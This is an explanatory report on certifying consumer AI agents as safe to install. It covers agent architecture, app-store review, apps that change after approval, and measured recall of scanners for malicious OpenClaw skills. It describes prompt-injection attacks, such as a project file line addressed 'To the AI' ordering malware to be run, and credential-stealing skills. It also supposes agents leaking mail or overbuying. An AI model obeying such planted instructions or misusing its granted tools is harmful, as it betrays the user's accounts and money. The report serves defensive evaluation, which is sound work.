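# What certifying a consumer AI agent as safe to install would require

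## What is installed, and what a certificate would state

A consumer AI agent is software that does errands for a person by acting through that person's accounts, files, browser and money, working out the steps as it goes. It is built around an AI model of the kind behind chatbots. A chatbot can help someone draft an email, but Ortutay (2026) explains in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that an agent can in theory receive a coworker's message, work out a likely reply and send it. NIST, the US government's standards institute, wrote in February 2026 in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* that agents already work alone for hours, manage email and calendars, and shop.

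In September 2026 two very large companies released such agents to consumers, who install them much like any other app. Someone buying a kettle can look for a testing body's mark on the box. A comparable mark for an agent would need supporting evidence, which is hard to choose because it isn't obvious what the buyer has installed or what "safe" would mean for it.

### Three products and one example

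Meta launched Muse on September 8, 2026, for adults in the United States. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it can open a browser, fill out forms, send email and book travel. *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* (Revell, 2026) also lists selling a car and making payments. According to *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026), Muse draws up its own plan and carries it out once the user has authorized it.

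OpenAI followed on September 29 with Dots, which run inside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own. The user can choose from more than 4,000 apps, according to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch statement. On December 2 the company extended Dots to its cheaper Plus plan worldwide. In one everyday example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a recently bought television now sells for $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

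OpenClaw is open-source, so anyone may read, copy and change its code. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, groups it with Dots and Muse as agents that retain context and keep working over time. With OpenClaw, much more depends on the person who sets it up. OpenAI's advice for developers on running "persistent agents like OpenClaw" lists precautions including sandboxing (confining the agent to a sealed-off part of a computer), automatic review and a separate identity for the agent. A household would presumably have to arrange these itself.

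The running example is a simpler agent than any of these. It reads its user's email, browses the web, and may spend a total of up to $200 a month without asking. A limit of $200 per purchase would make it a different and riskier product, since it could make ten purchases of $199 without asking.

Dots do not have this freedom yet. Under ChatGPT Wallet, the payment service that OpenAI introduced in November, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. But Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, quotes the company as expecting users to eventually pre-approve purchases within "spending limits, purchase categories, or time periods". The example is therefore ahead of the current product, though probably not by much.

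### How the parts work together

Suppose the user types: order the same water filter as last time, if it costs less than $40.

The harness, the ordinary software around the model, acts first. It assembles a text containing the system instructions (the provider's rules on what the agent is for and what it must not do), the user's request, any relevant notes from the agent's stored memory, and a list of tools. A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside itself, such as searching the mailbox, opening a web page or paying. The harness sends this text to the model, which returns text that names a tool and fills in the details, such as a mailbox search for "water filter". The harness runs the search, adds the old receipt to the text, and sends it all back to the model. The model then selects the browser to find the filter on sale, and after that the payment tool,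 with a seller and an amount.

In *SoK*, a survey of ways to attack agents, Dehghantanha (2026) describes an agent's operation as a loop of planning, selecting a tool, executing and updating. The loop repeats until the agent has met the goal, a budget has run out or the model refuses. The model only produces text, and the harness acts on it, so Dehghantanha advises engineers to treat the model as an "untrusted code generator" and to check its output before running it.

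The $200 limit shows why the division matters. An engineer can write the limit into the harness or the payment service, where code compares the total with the limit and rejects the payment if the total is higher. The engineer can also write it into the system instructions, as a sentence the model will usually follow. The user sees the same settings screen either way.

The last two parts of the agent are skills and connected accounts. A skill is an installable add-on of written instructions, sometimes with code, that tells the agent how to do some task. Strangers can write skills, including malicious ones. Connected accounts are the mailbox, the card and whatever else the user has linked, and they strongly affect how much harm the agent can do. In the example, losses on the card are limited to $200 a month, but there is no such limit on the harm possible through the mailbox, which holds private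 messages and receives the password-reset links for the user's other accounts. The agent can leak any of this even without permission to send email, because an agent that can open web pages can also type into a form on one.

All this makes an agent harder to describe in advance than ordinary software. Oswal and Cadeddu, whose company builds controls for business agents, point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) that a person can list the calls an ordinary service will make by reading its code. With an agent, the model selects the action and composes its details at the moment of use. A rule that lets the agent reach the payment service therefore does not determine which payments it will make.

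### What sits on the phone, and who can change the rest

Very little of Muse is on the phone. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), written by one of the Meta engineers behind the product, describes the phone apps as clients that connect to a computer in the cloud. Each user has their own cloud computer, which holds their data and the credentials for connected services. The harness runs in an isolated section of that computer and cannot read the real credentials. Each dot also has its own cloud computer. Installing Muse puts a client on the buyer's phone, and the phone's permission requests cover only what that client can access there.

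| Part | Where it sits in a cloud agent | Who can change it after installation |
|---|---|---|
| App | The user's device | The provider, through an update |
| Model | Remote servers | The provider |
| System instructions | The provider's systems | The provider |
| Harness and tools | The user's cloud computer | The provider; in Muse's case also the agent, which can build tools |
| Skills | The user's cloud computer | The provider, the user, outside authors, sometimes the agent |
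| Stored memory | The user's cloud computer | The agent as it works, and the user |
| Connected accounts | Other companies' services | The user and those companies |

Only the item in the first row is on the device. Someone who runs OpenClaw on a home computer moves several of the other items there too, and gains some say over when they change. But the model may still run on a company's servers, and that company can replace it.

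These changes are frequent. On October 28, a month after launch, OpenAI began letting some users text their dots through an outside messaging company, which now handles those messages. The wallet followed on November 13. By December 2, OpenAI was planning to give dots their own email addresses, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). An assessor who examined a dot on launch day would have seen an agent with no wallet and no way to receive a text. Muse can change without a release. Sheasha describes an agent that "builds its own tools, and edits itself".

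### Why "safe" is not yet a claim

Sheasha's product announcement is unusually frank in admitting that Muse "can and will still make mistakes". Meta expects them to be "much less frequent" and to do "much less damage" because of the safety systems around Muse. That may well be true, but nobody can check it because it gives no number or baseline. For an assessor to confirm or refute it, the claim would have to specify a harm, a rate and the conditions of use.

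Dehghantanha's list of what attackers want from an agent includes private data, unauthorized transactions and higher bills for the victim. For the example agent, the obvious harms to consider are a purchase the user did not ask for and a private email that reaches a stranger. An assessor who counts only unrequested purchases could pass an agent that leaks private email every week.

A certificate would also need to state how often the agent does harm, as a rate with a denominator, such as harmful errands per 10,000. Suppose the rate is one in 10,000 and a busy user gives the agent five errands a day, or 1,825 a year. If errands are independent, the chance of at least one harmful errand in *n* tries at a rate *p* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about 17% a year for this user. At one in 100,000, it falls to about 1.8%. Many buyers would accept that chance of getting an unwanted water filter but not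 of having their bank account drained. For a provider with a million such users, one in 100,000 means about 50 harmful errands a day. "Rarely goes wrong" could describe any of these figures. Dehghantanha proposes measures with names like "Unsafe Action Rate", which would help, but somebody still has to decide which actions count as unsafe.

The conditions matter because the errands are often not independent. Someone trying to misdirect agents can put the same text on a popular web page and wait for thousands of them to read it. An agent may have an excellent record over a month without attacks and still fail nearly every time on that page. A rate is therefore meaningful only if it is stated with the tasks, websites and tools involved, and whether an attacker was present.

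A checkable claim about the example might be that this version of the agent makes a purchase its user did not request on at most one in 100,000 household shopping errands when no attacker is present. This is much narrower than "safe to install", and whether anyone could gather the evidence for it is a separate question.

### What a certificate has to fix

A certificate needs more than the claim. For the example agent, its issuer would have to settle six things:

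- The claim, with its harm and its rate, as above.
- The scope, meaning the exact versions, tools, permissions and uses it covers. Here that would be a named model and harness, the mailbox, browser and payment tools, a $200 monthly limit, and either no added skills or a fixed list of them.
- The evidence: what the assessor examined, ran or observed, and how much of it.
- The assessor, including who paid for the work.
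- The period of validity, as a date or as an event, such as the next change of model.
- The grounds for withdrawal, for instance a confirmed leak of a user's mail, and who has the duty to report one.

The certificate's scope is likely to cause the most trouble with buyers. A person who reads "certified" on a product page will reasonably assume it covers the agent as they use it, including the 20 apps they have connected and the skill they installed last night, when the assessor may have examined only three tools.

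Buyers may also see reviews, attestations and certificates, which look alike on a product page. In a review, the company that will distribute the product inspects it against its own rules and accepts or rejects it, as app stores do. In an attestation, an independent practitioner reports on whether an organization's statements about its controls are fair. The best-known examples are the SOC 2 reports that software companies show to business customers. If the provider states that two employees must approve every change to the payment tool, the practitioner can check whether they do, but that result concerns the provider's conduct and doesn't establish what the agent will buy.

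Certification is a third party's statement that a defined product, process or organization meets a stated standard. Which of these was certified matters, because a provider can hold a genuine certificate for how it manages information security and display the badge next to an agent that no outsider has ever run. The word "attestation" can add to the confusion, because some engineers use it for something else. Oswal and Cadeddu use it to mean a signed record of an agent's actions that a customer can verify without the vendor's help.

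### Three kinds of evidence, three risks

An assessor can gather evidence in three ways. A static audit examines code, configuration, permissions and documents without running the agent. In the example, an auditor would look in the harness for the code that compares the month's spending with $200. Pre-release testing runs the agent on chosen tasks and attacks before it is certified, perhaps on a few thousand shopping errands in imitation stores, some with traps in their pages. Runtime monitoring observes the agent's actions in real use, with or without the ability to stop them. Muse has a monitor that can stop them. Its traffic with the outside world passes through a component that Meta calls Sentinel, which the agent cannot override. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) likewise lists a separate check before a dot acts.

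The evidence has to address three risks. The first is prompt injection, in which text the agent reads makes it follow instructions from someone other than its user. Dehghantanha gives the example of a coding assistant that downloads a project whose introductory file contains a line addressed "To the AI", telling it to fetch and run a malicious program. For the shopping agent, the line could be in a product description.

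Emergent tool misuse occurs when an agent uses permitted tools in a harmful way that no attacker caused and no designer intended. For example, the user asks for the lowest price per filter, and the agent spends $190 on a five-year supply while following its instructions and staying within its spending limit.

Drift is a change in the agent's behavior after assessment, caused by updates to its parts or by what it has stored. For example, the provider may replace the model. Or, after the user once accepts a different brand of filter, the agent may save a note that substitutes are fine and apply it months later to an order for allergy tablets.

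## How app stores review software, and what changes with agents

Most people will get an agent's phone app from Apple's App Store or Google Play, and both companies review apps before listing them. This review suits apps whose abilities are mostly in the file the developer uploads. It suits agents poorly because much of what they can do is not in that file.

### From developer account to listing

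A developer needs an account before submitting anything. Apple refused more than 138,000 developer enrollments in 2025 and closed 193,000 existing accounts over fraud concerns, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). Google, which also verifies developers, banned more than 80,000 accounts that had tried to publish harmful apps.

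The developer then uploads the app as a bundle (the program with its images and other files) and adds a description, privacy information and notes for the reviewer. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) require the developer to provide a working demo account or a demo mode if the app has a login, to keep the app's servers running during the review, and to describe every new feature specifically in the notes.

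Apple scans each app for malware and uses machine learning to look for malicious patterns, compare the app with others and flag suspicious changes in updates. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app and keeps checking after publication, according to Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps*.

Human reviewers work alongside the software. Apple promises that experts review every app, and its *App Review* page includes updates in that promise. In 2025 that meant reviewing about 25,000 submissions a day, so reviewers presumably spent little time on most of them.

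Reviewers can also consider which permissions an app requests, but the phone's operating system provides much of the protection. It runs each app in a sandbox with its own storage area. To use the camera, contacts or location, an app must request access through the system, which prompts the user. A reviewer can reject a flashlight app that requests access to contacts. If the reviewer misses it, the user can still refuse, and the phone enforces the refusal every time the app runs. Apple also requires developers to disclose any sharing of personal data with third-party AI and get explicit permission first, 9to5Mac reported.

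Both companies can also act after an app is published. Apple removed 166,899 apps in 2025. Google's Play Protect scans more than 350 billion Android apps a day, according to Google (2026), a total that must include the same app on many phones.

### What the rejection figures measure

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists 9,100,620 submissions reviewed and 2,093,244 (23%) rejected. It also lists 387,087 submissions that Apple approved after an earlier rejection. It lists 1,354,418 rejections under the "performance" rules and 151,159 under the "safety" rules.

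Neither figure measures how many apps were dangerous. The performance rules cover hidden features as well as crashes and unfinished apps. The safety rules cover offensive content as well as physical harm and data security, while privacy comes under "legal". One submission can break several rules, and a developer can submit the same app many times. Apple attributes 90,608 of the removals to fraud and 72,271 to a cleanup of outdated apps.

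Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps in 2025, down from 2.36 million in 2024. Engadget reports that Google attributes the drop to better defenses, which deter people from trying. That could well be right, but the number would also fall if the checks missed more violating apps.

A useful measure of app review as a safety check is its recall, the share of harmful apps it catches. Stores can't calculate this exactly because they know only about the missed apps they later find. Apple publishes a partial count of those. In 2025, it removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as ordinary games or utilities and then changed to commit financial fraud. That year it also rejected just over 22,000 submissions for hidden or undocumented features. The two categories don't match exactly, but Apple seems to have caught more of this kind of deception after approval than before.

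The false positive rate, the share of harmless apps that review wrongly flags, is no easier to estimate. Apple received 26,305 appeals against removals and restored 423 apps, fewer than 2%. Apple says most of these appeals concern illegal or fraudulent apps, but it also decides the appeals.

Outside testing gives a better idea of what gets through review. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand and found that 109 could make nude images of people without their consent, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*. Another 16 refused some attempts but not all. These results still can't be used to calculate recall, the share of such apps that review catches, because nobody outside the stores knows how many they turned away.

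The result is still useful for thinking about agents, because the harm from these apps depends on the picture and request a user supplies after the review. The apps are marketed as playful photo editors, and a reviewer who swaps two faces in a vacation photo will see the advertised function working.

### The assumption underneath

All the checks before listing depend on the user running the same software the reviewer saw. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* therefore bar Mac App Store apps from downloading code or resources that "significantly change the app from what we see during the review process". An agent that installs skills containing code would have trouble complying. This rule doesn't keep people from using OpenClaw, because they can install it on a computer without going through any store.

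The corresponding rule for iPhone apps is guideline 2.5.2. An app must be complete in its bundle and read and write data only in its own storage area. It may not download or run code that adds or changes features in itself or another app. Apple makes a limited exception for apps that teach programming, as long as the user can see and edit all the code.

The rule applies to code, and apps have always downloaded other content too. A news app can display an article about bank transfers without making a transfer, so the reviewer can treat the article as data. The distinction between code and data is much less clear for an agent, because text it downloads can change what it does next. A web page with a hidden instruction is not code in the usual sense, and neither is a skill made up only of written instructions.

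### Replit and Vibecode

In early 2026, Apple applied guideline 2.5.2 to Replit and Vibecode, two apps that offer "vibe coding", in which a user describes software in ordinary language and an AI model writes it. Apple held back updates to both until their developers made changes, according to MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps*, which draws on reporting by The Information.

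Apple's stated reason was that certain features broke its long-standing ban on running code that changes an app's own functions or those of other apps. The company denied having any rule against vibe coding itself. Johnivan (2026), in *The Hidden Problem With ‘Vibe Coding’ Apps on Apple’s App Store*, likewise writes that Apple's concern is apps that change what they do after their first review.

Replit displayed the software its users made in a browser window inside its own app. Apple expected to approve Replit's update if the app opened that software in an external browser instead. Reviewers told Vibecode that they would probably approve its update if the app stopped generating software for Apple devices.

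The developers objected partly on commercial grounds. Replit had not been able to update its app since January, and it partly blamed the delay for the app's fall from first to third among free developer tools. Some developers also saw a conflict of interest, since vibe coding competes with Apple's programming tool, Xcode, and lets people make software that never passes through the App Store.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much that incentive mattered. But the change Apple wanted from Replit shows how narrow the rule is. The generated program would be the same in either browser, and no reviewer would have inspected it. Moving it would keep the approved app as Apple had reviewed it, but would do little for a user worried about the generated program.

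Cloud agents are in a similar position from the start. If Muse edited itself inside the iPhone app, that would look like a plain breach of Apple's guideline 2.5.2. But Muse edits itself in the cloud, so the app on the phone can stay as Apple approved it.

### Functions that appear after approval

Some developers deliberately break the assumption. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a WIRED investigation of more than 400 linked domains and apps, many of which posed as everyday services such as language lessons or workout coaching. After each download, the app sends a server details such as the user's language and where the user came from. The server's reply determines whether the app shows its innocent version or one that makes explicit images from uploaded photos. Arriving through an ad on Meta's platforms seems to be one trigger for the explicit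 version. A reviewer who opens the app in the ordinary way would see language lessons. The network had been publishing apps for about a year, sometimes dozens in a week.

Apple had been under pressure over "nudification" apps for months. In January, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 47 of them in the App Store (Rechsteiner, 2026, *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*). A follow-up in April found that the store's own search suggestions and ads were leading people to them (Mendes, 2026, *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*).

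On October 16, 2026, Apple published guideline 2.5.19. According to すまほん!!'s *審査後に「変身」する悪質アプリ、ついにアップルが強硬策* (2026), it bans hidden, dormant or undocumented features in apps, and a developer who tries to conceal one in the compiled program, for instance by scrambling the code, can lose both the app and the account.

Little of this is new. Guideline 2.3.1 already banned hidden features, and Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, notes that Apple presented the change as a restatement. Rijo also finds that Apple's announcement is about apps that change after approval, while the wording of the published guideline focuses on what a developer hides in the app. In the network that WIRED investigated, the important decision was made on a server.

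Tsai argues that review can't prevent this kind of switch and can only punish it afterwards. That seems right for switches made on the server, because a reviewer would have to know how the server will respond to another user next month. Clearer penalties may still deter some developers, since an expelled developer has to get a new account.

Penalties also have a drawback. Tsai quotes Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run App Review and wrote its guidelines, on a termination notice that identified no app, version or date. If a certifier withdrew a certificate with a notice that vague, neither the provider nor the buyer would learn from it what had gone wrong.

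### The precedent of voice-assistant skills

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, is a closer precedent for cloud agents than most phone apps. Outside developers write "skills" for it, such as quizzes or recipe readers. Amazon reviews a skill before listing it, but the skill's code can run on the developer's server, which receives the user's request and sends a reply.

Lentzsch and colleagues studied 90,194 of these skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their findings as weak vetting, arbitrary names, incomplete disclosure of permissions and changes on the server after approval. For example, a developer could get a quiz skill approved, then edit the server a month later so that the quiz asks winners for their phone number. Nothing on the speaker would change, and Amazon would receive no update to review.

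An agent has the same weakness, and two differences make it worse. The quiz developer had to decide to deceive people, but an agent's behavior can change just because its provider switched to a model that seemed better. An agent with access to the mailbox can also look up the user's phone number, which a quiz developer has to persuade the user to provide.

### Apple's plans for agents

In May 2026 The Information reported that Apple was looking for a way to allow agents in the App Store while keeping its privacy and security standards. *Apple is working on App Store rules for AI agents*, KNTS's article on the report, says Apple wanted to stop rogue agents from deleting content, breaking workflows or taking other unintended actions. KNTS thought Apple might explain its approach at its developer conference in June.

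It is unclear whether the plan has become policy. The October revision did not include it. The three changes Rijo lists concern user-generated content, hidden functions, and apps that facilitate human trafficking or child exploitation. The November 2025 edition of the guidelines had a section for mini apps, chatbots and plug-ins, but none for agents. Apple therefore seems to review agents under the rules it wrote for apps in general.

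Any agent rules would also affect Apple's competitors. The same report described a new Siri that might book flights and send calendar invitations through other companies' apps, which is much of what Muse and Dots do.

### The shopping agent in review

Suppose a small company submits the shopping agent from the running example, along with a demo account whose tidy mailbox holds 30 messages. The reviewer asks the agent to buy a water filter, watches the order go through and checks what access the app requests. The most important request, for access to the user's online mailbox, won't appear in the phone's prompts because users typically grant it on the mail company's own consent page. A careful reviewer can check that page too.

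| What the user grants | What a reviewer can check | What the model chooses later |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the mailbox | Whether the agent needs it, and whether it asks for more than reading | Which messages to open and what to copy from them |
| Using the network | Whether it fits the app's purpose | Which sites to visit and what to type into them |
| Spending $200 a month | Whether the app states the limit clearly | What to buy, and from whom |

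Each request is reasonable for a shopping agent, and the reviewer would be right to allow them all. A week later, the agent could still copy a bank statement from the mailbox into a form on a fake shop's website, using access the user had granted and without any change to the app. The sandbox would not block this, because the phone would only be exchanging ordinary traffic with the provider's server.

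A reviewer could plant a hostile message in the demo mailbox. A single test would catch an agent that nearly always obeys such messages, but would almost always miss one that obeys them 1% of the time. The reviewer also wouldn't know if the company later changed the model on its servers, since that requires no new submission. The reviewer would also miss an order of 40 filters that no attacker prompted, unless it happened during the review.

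App store review still links an app to a developer with an account and published contact details, which matters more for an unknown company than for Meta. But it covers only the company that submitted the app, not the people who wrote skills that the user adds later from a separate registry such as OpenClaw's ClawHub.

Review can also help limit an agent's permissions. An app without access to the phone's photos can't upload them, and an agent with read-only access to email can't delete the mailbox, even if a web page contains instructions to do so. These limits don't depend on the model's choices, so a reviewer who makes a developer request less access reduces the possible harm for every user. For a cloud agent, though, the mail company or bank enforces most of the important limits through the connected accounts, and the app store has no control over them.

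Finally, a store can remove the product, though it may not do so promptly. Koc and colleagues cite research that found many rule-breaking browser extensions were still available after they had been discovered. Even prompt removal mainly stops new installations, and it leaves a cloud agent running with access to the user's accounts. People who reach Muse through WhatsApp, or who text their dots, could keep doing so without the app. To stop the agent, the provider would have to shut it down, or the user, the mail company and the card issuer would have to cut off its access.

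## What scanning an agent's add-ons finds and misses

App stores do not review the skills that a user adds later from a separate registry. OpenClaw's registry, ClawHub, automatically scans every skill published there. This is a static audit, meaning it examines the skill's files without running them. Researchers have measured this kind of scanning in more detail than any other static audit of agents, so their results give the best available indication of what such an audit can contribute to a certificate.

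A ClawHub skill is a small folder. Its main file holds instructions that the agent loads when the skill's description seems to fit the task. Only about 10% of the skills that Koc and colleagues collected on May 31, 2026 included any code files, so a conventional virus scanner has little to examine in most skills.

### How scanning began

Early in 2026 the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. They posed as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarizers and Gmail connectors. A typical one had a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to first install another program, which stole passwords and browser data. By February 16 ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones.

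VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines, also found malicious skills. Its *From Automation to Infection*, published on February 2, 2026, reported hundreds of skills with malicious characteristics among the 3,016 it had analyzed. One user had published 314 of them. No antivirus engine flagged this user's "Yahoo Finance" skill, which contained almost no code and instead gave directions for getting a harmful program from another website.

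OpenClaw then arranged for VirusTotal to scan everything on ClawHub, as The Hacker News reported that month.

### From upload to verdict

In the original procedure, as OpenClaw describes it, ClawHub packs the skill's files together and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any file changes. If VirusTotal already has a verdict for that fingerprint, ClawHub uses it. Otherwise, ClawHub uploads the files to VirusTotal, and one of Google's Gemini models reads the instructions and any scripts and summarizes what the skill would do, such as downloading outside code or reading sensitive data.

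ClawHub automatically approves skills that receive a "benign" verdict. It puts a warning on suspicious skills but leaves them available, and it blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans every active skill daily. OpenClaw told users that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe.

By the end of May, ClawHub was using three scanners. Koc and colleagues describe what each examines and where its blind spots are:

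| Scanner | What goes in | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | The skill's files and the web addresses in them | Known malware and sites with a bad reputation | Excessive access and undisclosed behavior |
| Static analysis | Patterns in the text and code | Exposed passwords, dangerous commands, untrusted download sources | Whether the skill's purpose justifies what it found |
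| SkillSpector, from the chipmaker NVIDIA | The instructions and the abilities the skill declares | Excessive access, and a mismatch between what the skill declares and what it does | Known malware, code it did not receive, and behavior when the skill runs |

A review system called ClawScan combines scan results with information about the publisher and rates each skill clean, suspicious or malicious. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, produced 99.6% of the verdicts in the May collection. ClawHub also prepares a "skill card" describing each skill. Digital signatures, which would let users confirm who published a skill and that nobody had altered it, were still only a proposal.

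### Three scanners that rarely agree

Koc and colleagues compared the three scanners on 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, but 29,153 of those (81.9%) were flagged by only one. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the collection. If the scanners had flagged skills independently, all three would have flagged about 167, so they agreed more than they would by chance, but not much more.

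The 81.9% figure depends heavily on SkillSpector, which flagged nearly half of all skills and accounted for 26,527 of the 29,153 skills that only one scanner flagged. But the other two scanners, which each flagged fewer than 8% of skills, also rarely agreed. Of the 9,073 skills that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 586.

The scanners disagree because they examine different things. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan rated malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 14. Of the 25,504 skills that ClawScan rated suspicious, SkillSpector flagged about 75% and VirusTotal about 13%. Known malware and requests for excessive access need not occur in the same skill.

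These results don't show how many malicious skills the scanners catch. ClawScan's verdicts are automated, and it had the scanners' results when it made them, so VirusTotal's 150 out of 206 doesn't measure recall. The number of malicious skills among the 41,743 that ClawScan rated clean is also unknown. Koc and the other researchers, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, say their labels are not ground truth. But their result on overlap doesn't depend on the labels. A certifier who relied on VirusTotal alone, or on static analysis alone, would miss about 90% of the skills that the other two scanners flag. With SkillSpector alone, the figure would be about 30%, but only because it flags so much of the catalog.

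Two add-ons whose publishers seem to have meant no harm show why a flag is hard to interpret. One, a skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer, scored 100 on SkillSpector's risk scale but still got a clean verdict because its publisher openly explains that it uses the user's existing login. The other, a remote control for Roku televisions published by a known OpenClaw maintainer, got a suspicious verdict because it could also accept commands through a messaging app and its publisher didn't make this clear.

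ClawScan rated 37.8% of all skills in ClawHub's catalog suspicious. If ClawHub still attaches a warning to each of these, many users will presumably learn to click past the warnings.

### Tests with known answers

To measure recall, researchers need skills they already know to be malicious. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from real attacks, 27 came from the test files of existing scanners, and a language model wrote the other 3,214.

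The team ran each generated skill with a coding agent in a sandbox and kept it if monitoring software or a second model confirmed the intended behavior. For attacks consisting only of instructions, it also kept skills that the agent recognized and refused, so not every skill it kept would have harmed a user. Two researchers checked a sample of 300 generated skills by hand and agreed with every label.

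The results for four configurations show how much depends on whether the attack is in code or in ordinary language:

| Scanner | Malicious code caught | Malicious instructions caught | Harmless skills flagged, of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 937 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 620 |
| Cisco, with a language model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 1,465 |
| Cisco, without one | 46.9% | 18.7% | 384 |

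In Guo and colleagues' results, Sentry's scanner caught nearly all of the malicious instructions, which doesn't support their abstract's claim that the strongest scanner "collapses" on them. Its weakness is that it also flagged 23% of the harmless skills. A language model can recognize that a skill installs a helper program or asks for an access token, but many useful skills do these things too.

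The scanners caught some kinds of instruction at rates far below their averages. AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8% of the skills that put false or biased content into the agent's answers, and Cisco's model-assisted scanner caught 32.1%. A skill like that could make a shopping agent recommend the water filter whose maker pays the skill's author.

VirusTotal caught only 21.6% of the malicious skills and flagged just four harmless ones. However, it caught 87.9% of the 703 real attacks. Those attacks were very similar, with 609 delivering malware and two accounts publishing 81% of the whole set. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the malware deliveries but only three of the 33 skills that stole login details. A registry that tested it on last month's attacks would rate it highly and might not discover this weakness until attackers changed their methods.

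VirusTotal's tiny number of false alarms may also make it look more accurate than it is. The harmless skills were popular ones that had passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal. In the larger collection from May, VirusTotal flagged 4.4% of the skills that ClawScan rated clean, though some of those may have been harmful.

Other tests found similar gaps. The static scanner in *SkillsMetric* (Chen and Ji, 2026) caught 93% of skills designed to leak data, but only 42% of prompt injections and none of the attacks that used common commands to destroy a computer's contents.

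*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) focused on skills that hide harm inside a plausible routine. It paired 91 such skills with ordinary requests, such as editing a document or drafting an email. Ten came from ClawHub, and the researchers made the rest by adding attacks to popular harmless skills. The strongest earlier scanner flagged 50 of the 91, and VirusTotal flagged none.

The team's own scanner, a language model with specially written instructions, flagged 80 of the 91 and only two of 50 harmless skills. This large improvement suggests that reading for meaning works much better than matching patterns. But the same researchers designed the attacks and the scanner, so the scanner would probably do worse against attackers it wasn't designed for.

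### Adding evidence from a sandbox

One way to reduce false alarms is to run the skill in a sandbox and see what it tries to do. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this adds to a static audit.

The researchers tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills that they had not used when adjusting the settings. Cisco's scanner in its default configuration caught 73 of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the harmless ones. Turning on its optional language model made it worse on both counts, and it caught 68 malicious skills and flagged 40 harmless ones. The researchers used a small model, so the result is weak evidence of how a stronger one would perform.

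In their own system, an AI agent tries out each skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes, with instructions to skip dangerous steps and record them. A larger model then weighs the evidence and gives a verdict. The researchers varied the evidence and kept the model the same:

| Evidence given to the model | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's files only | 54 | 21 |
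| Files and static findings | 28 | 3 |
| Files and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox record helped most. Adding only the static findings made the model far less likely to call anything malicious, which cut false alarms but also nearly halved the number of attacks it caught.

The remaining false alarms weren't all borderline. The system rated one research tool as malware, with a score of 92 out of 100, because the tool used an access key and its setup instructions downloaded an installer. According to the same report, the installer was harmless and the sandbox run had found no evidence of malware.

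Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill only once, and a skill that waits for a particular request, account or date may do nothing suspicious in five minutes. They also did not test skills that attackers had designed to get past the system. A certifier would have to expect such skills, because a certificate would make a skill more valuable to an attacker.

### What the rates mean in a catalog of 10,000

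A registry can't work out how many skills it will have to deal with from a scanner's recall and false positive rate alone. It also needs the base rate, the share of all skills that are malicious. If 200 of a catalog's 10,000 skills are malicious, the base rate is 2%.

Cisco's default scanner had a recall of 91% and a false positive rate of 55% in the test by Truong-Le and colleagues. At those rates, a scan of 10,000 skills, 200 of them malicious, would catch 182 malicious skills and flag 5,390 harmless ones. About one in 31 flagged skills would be malicious. If a person spent ten minutes on each flag, reviewing them all would take more than 900 hours.

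In the test by Guo and colleagues, VirusTotal had a recall of 21.6% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. At those rates, it would catch about 43 of the 200 malicious skills and flag about 10 harmless ones. About four in five flags would be correct, so the registry could reasonably block every flagged skill, but about 157 malicious skills would remain available.

A buyer is more interested in the skills that pass. The last column of this table shows how many of them are malicious, and the last two rows apply the same arithmetic to two other systems:

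| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Malicious skills among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scan | 0 | 0 | 200 of 10,000 (2%) |
| Cisco, default | 182 | 5,390 | 18 of 4,428 (0.4%) |
| VirusTotal | 43 | 10 | 157 of 9,947 (1.6%) |
| Sentry, with a language model | 197 | about 2,300 | 3 of about 7,500 (0.04%) |
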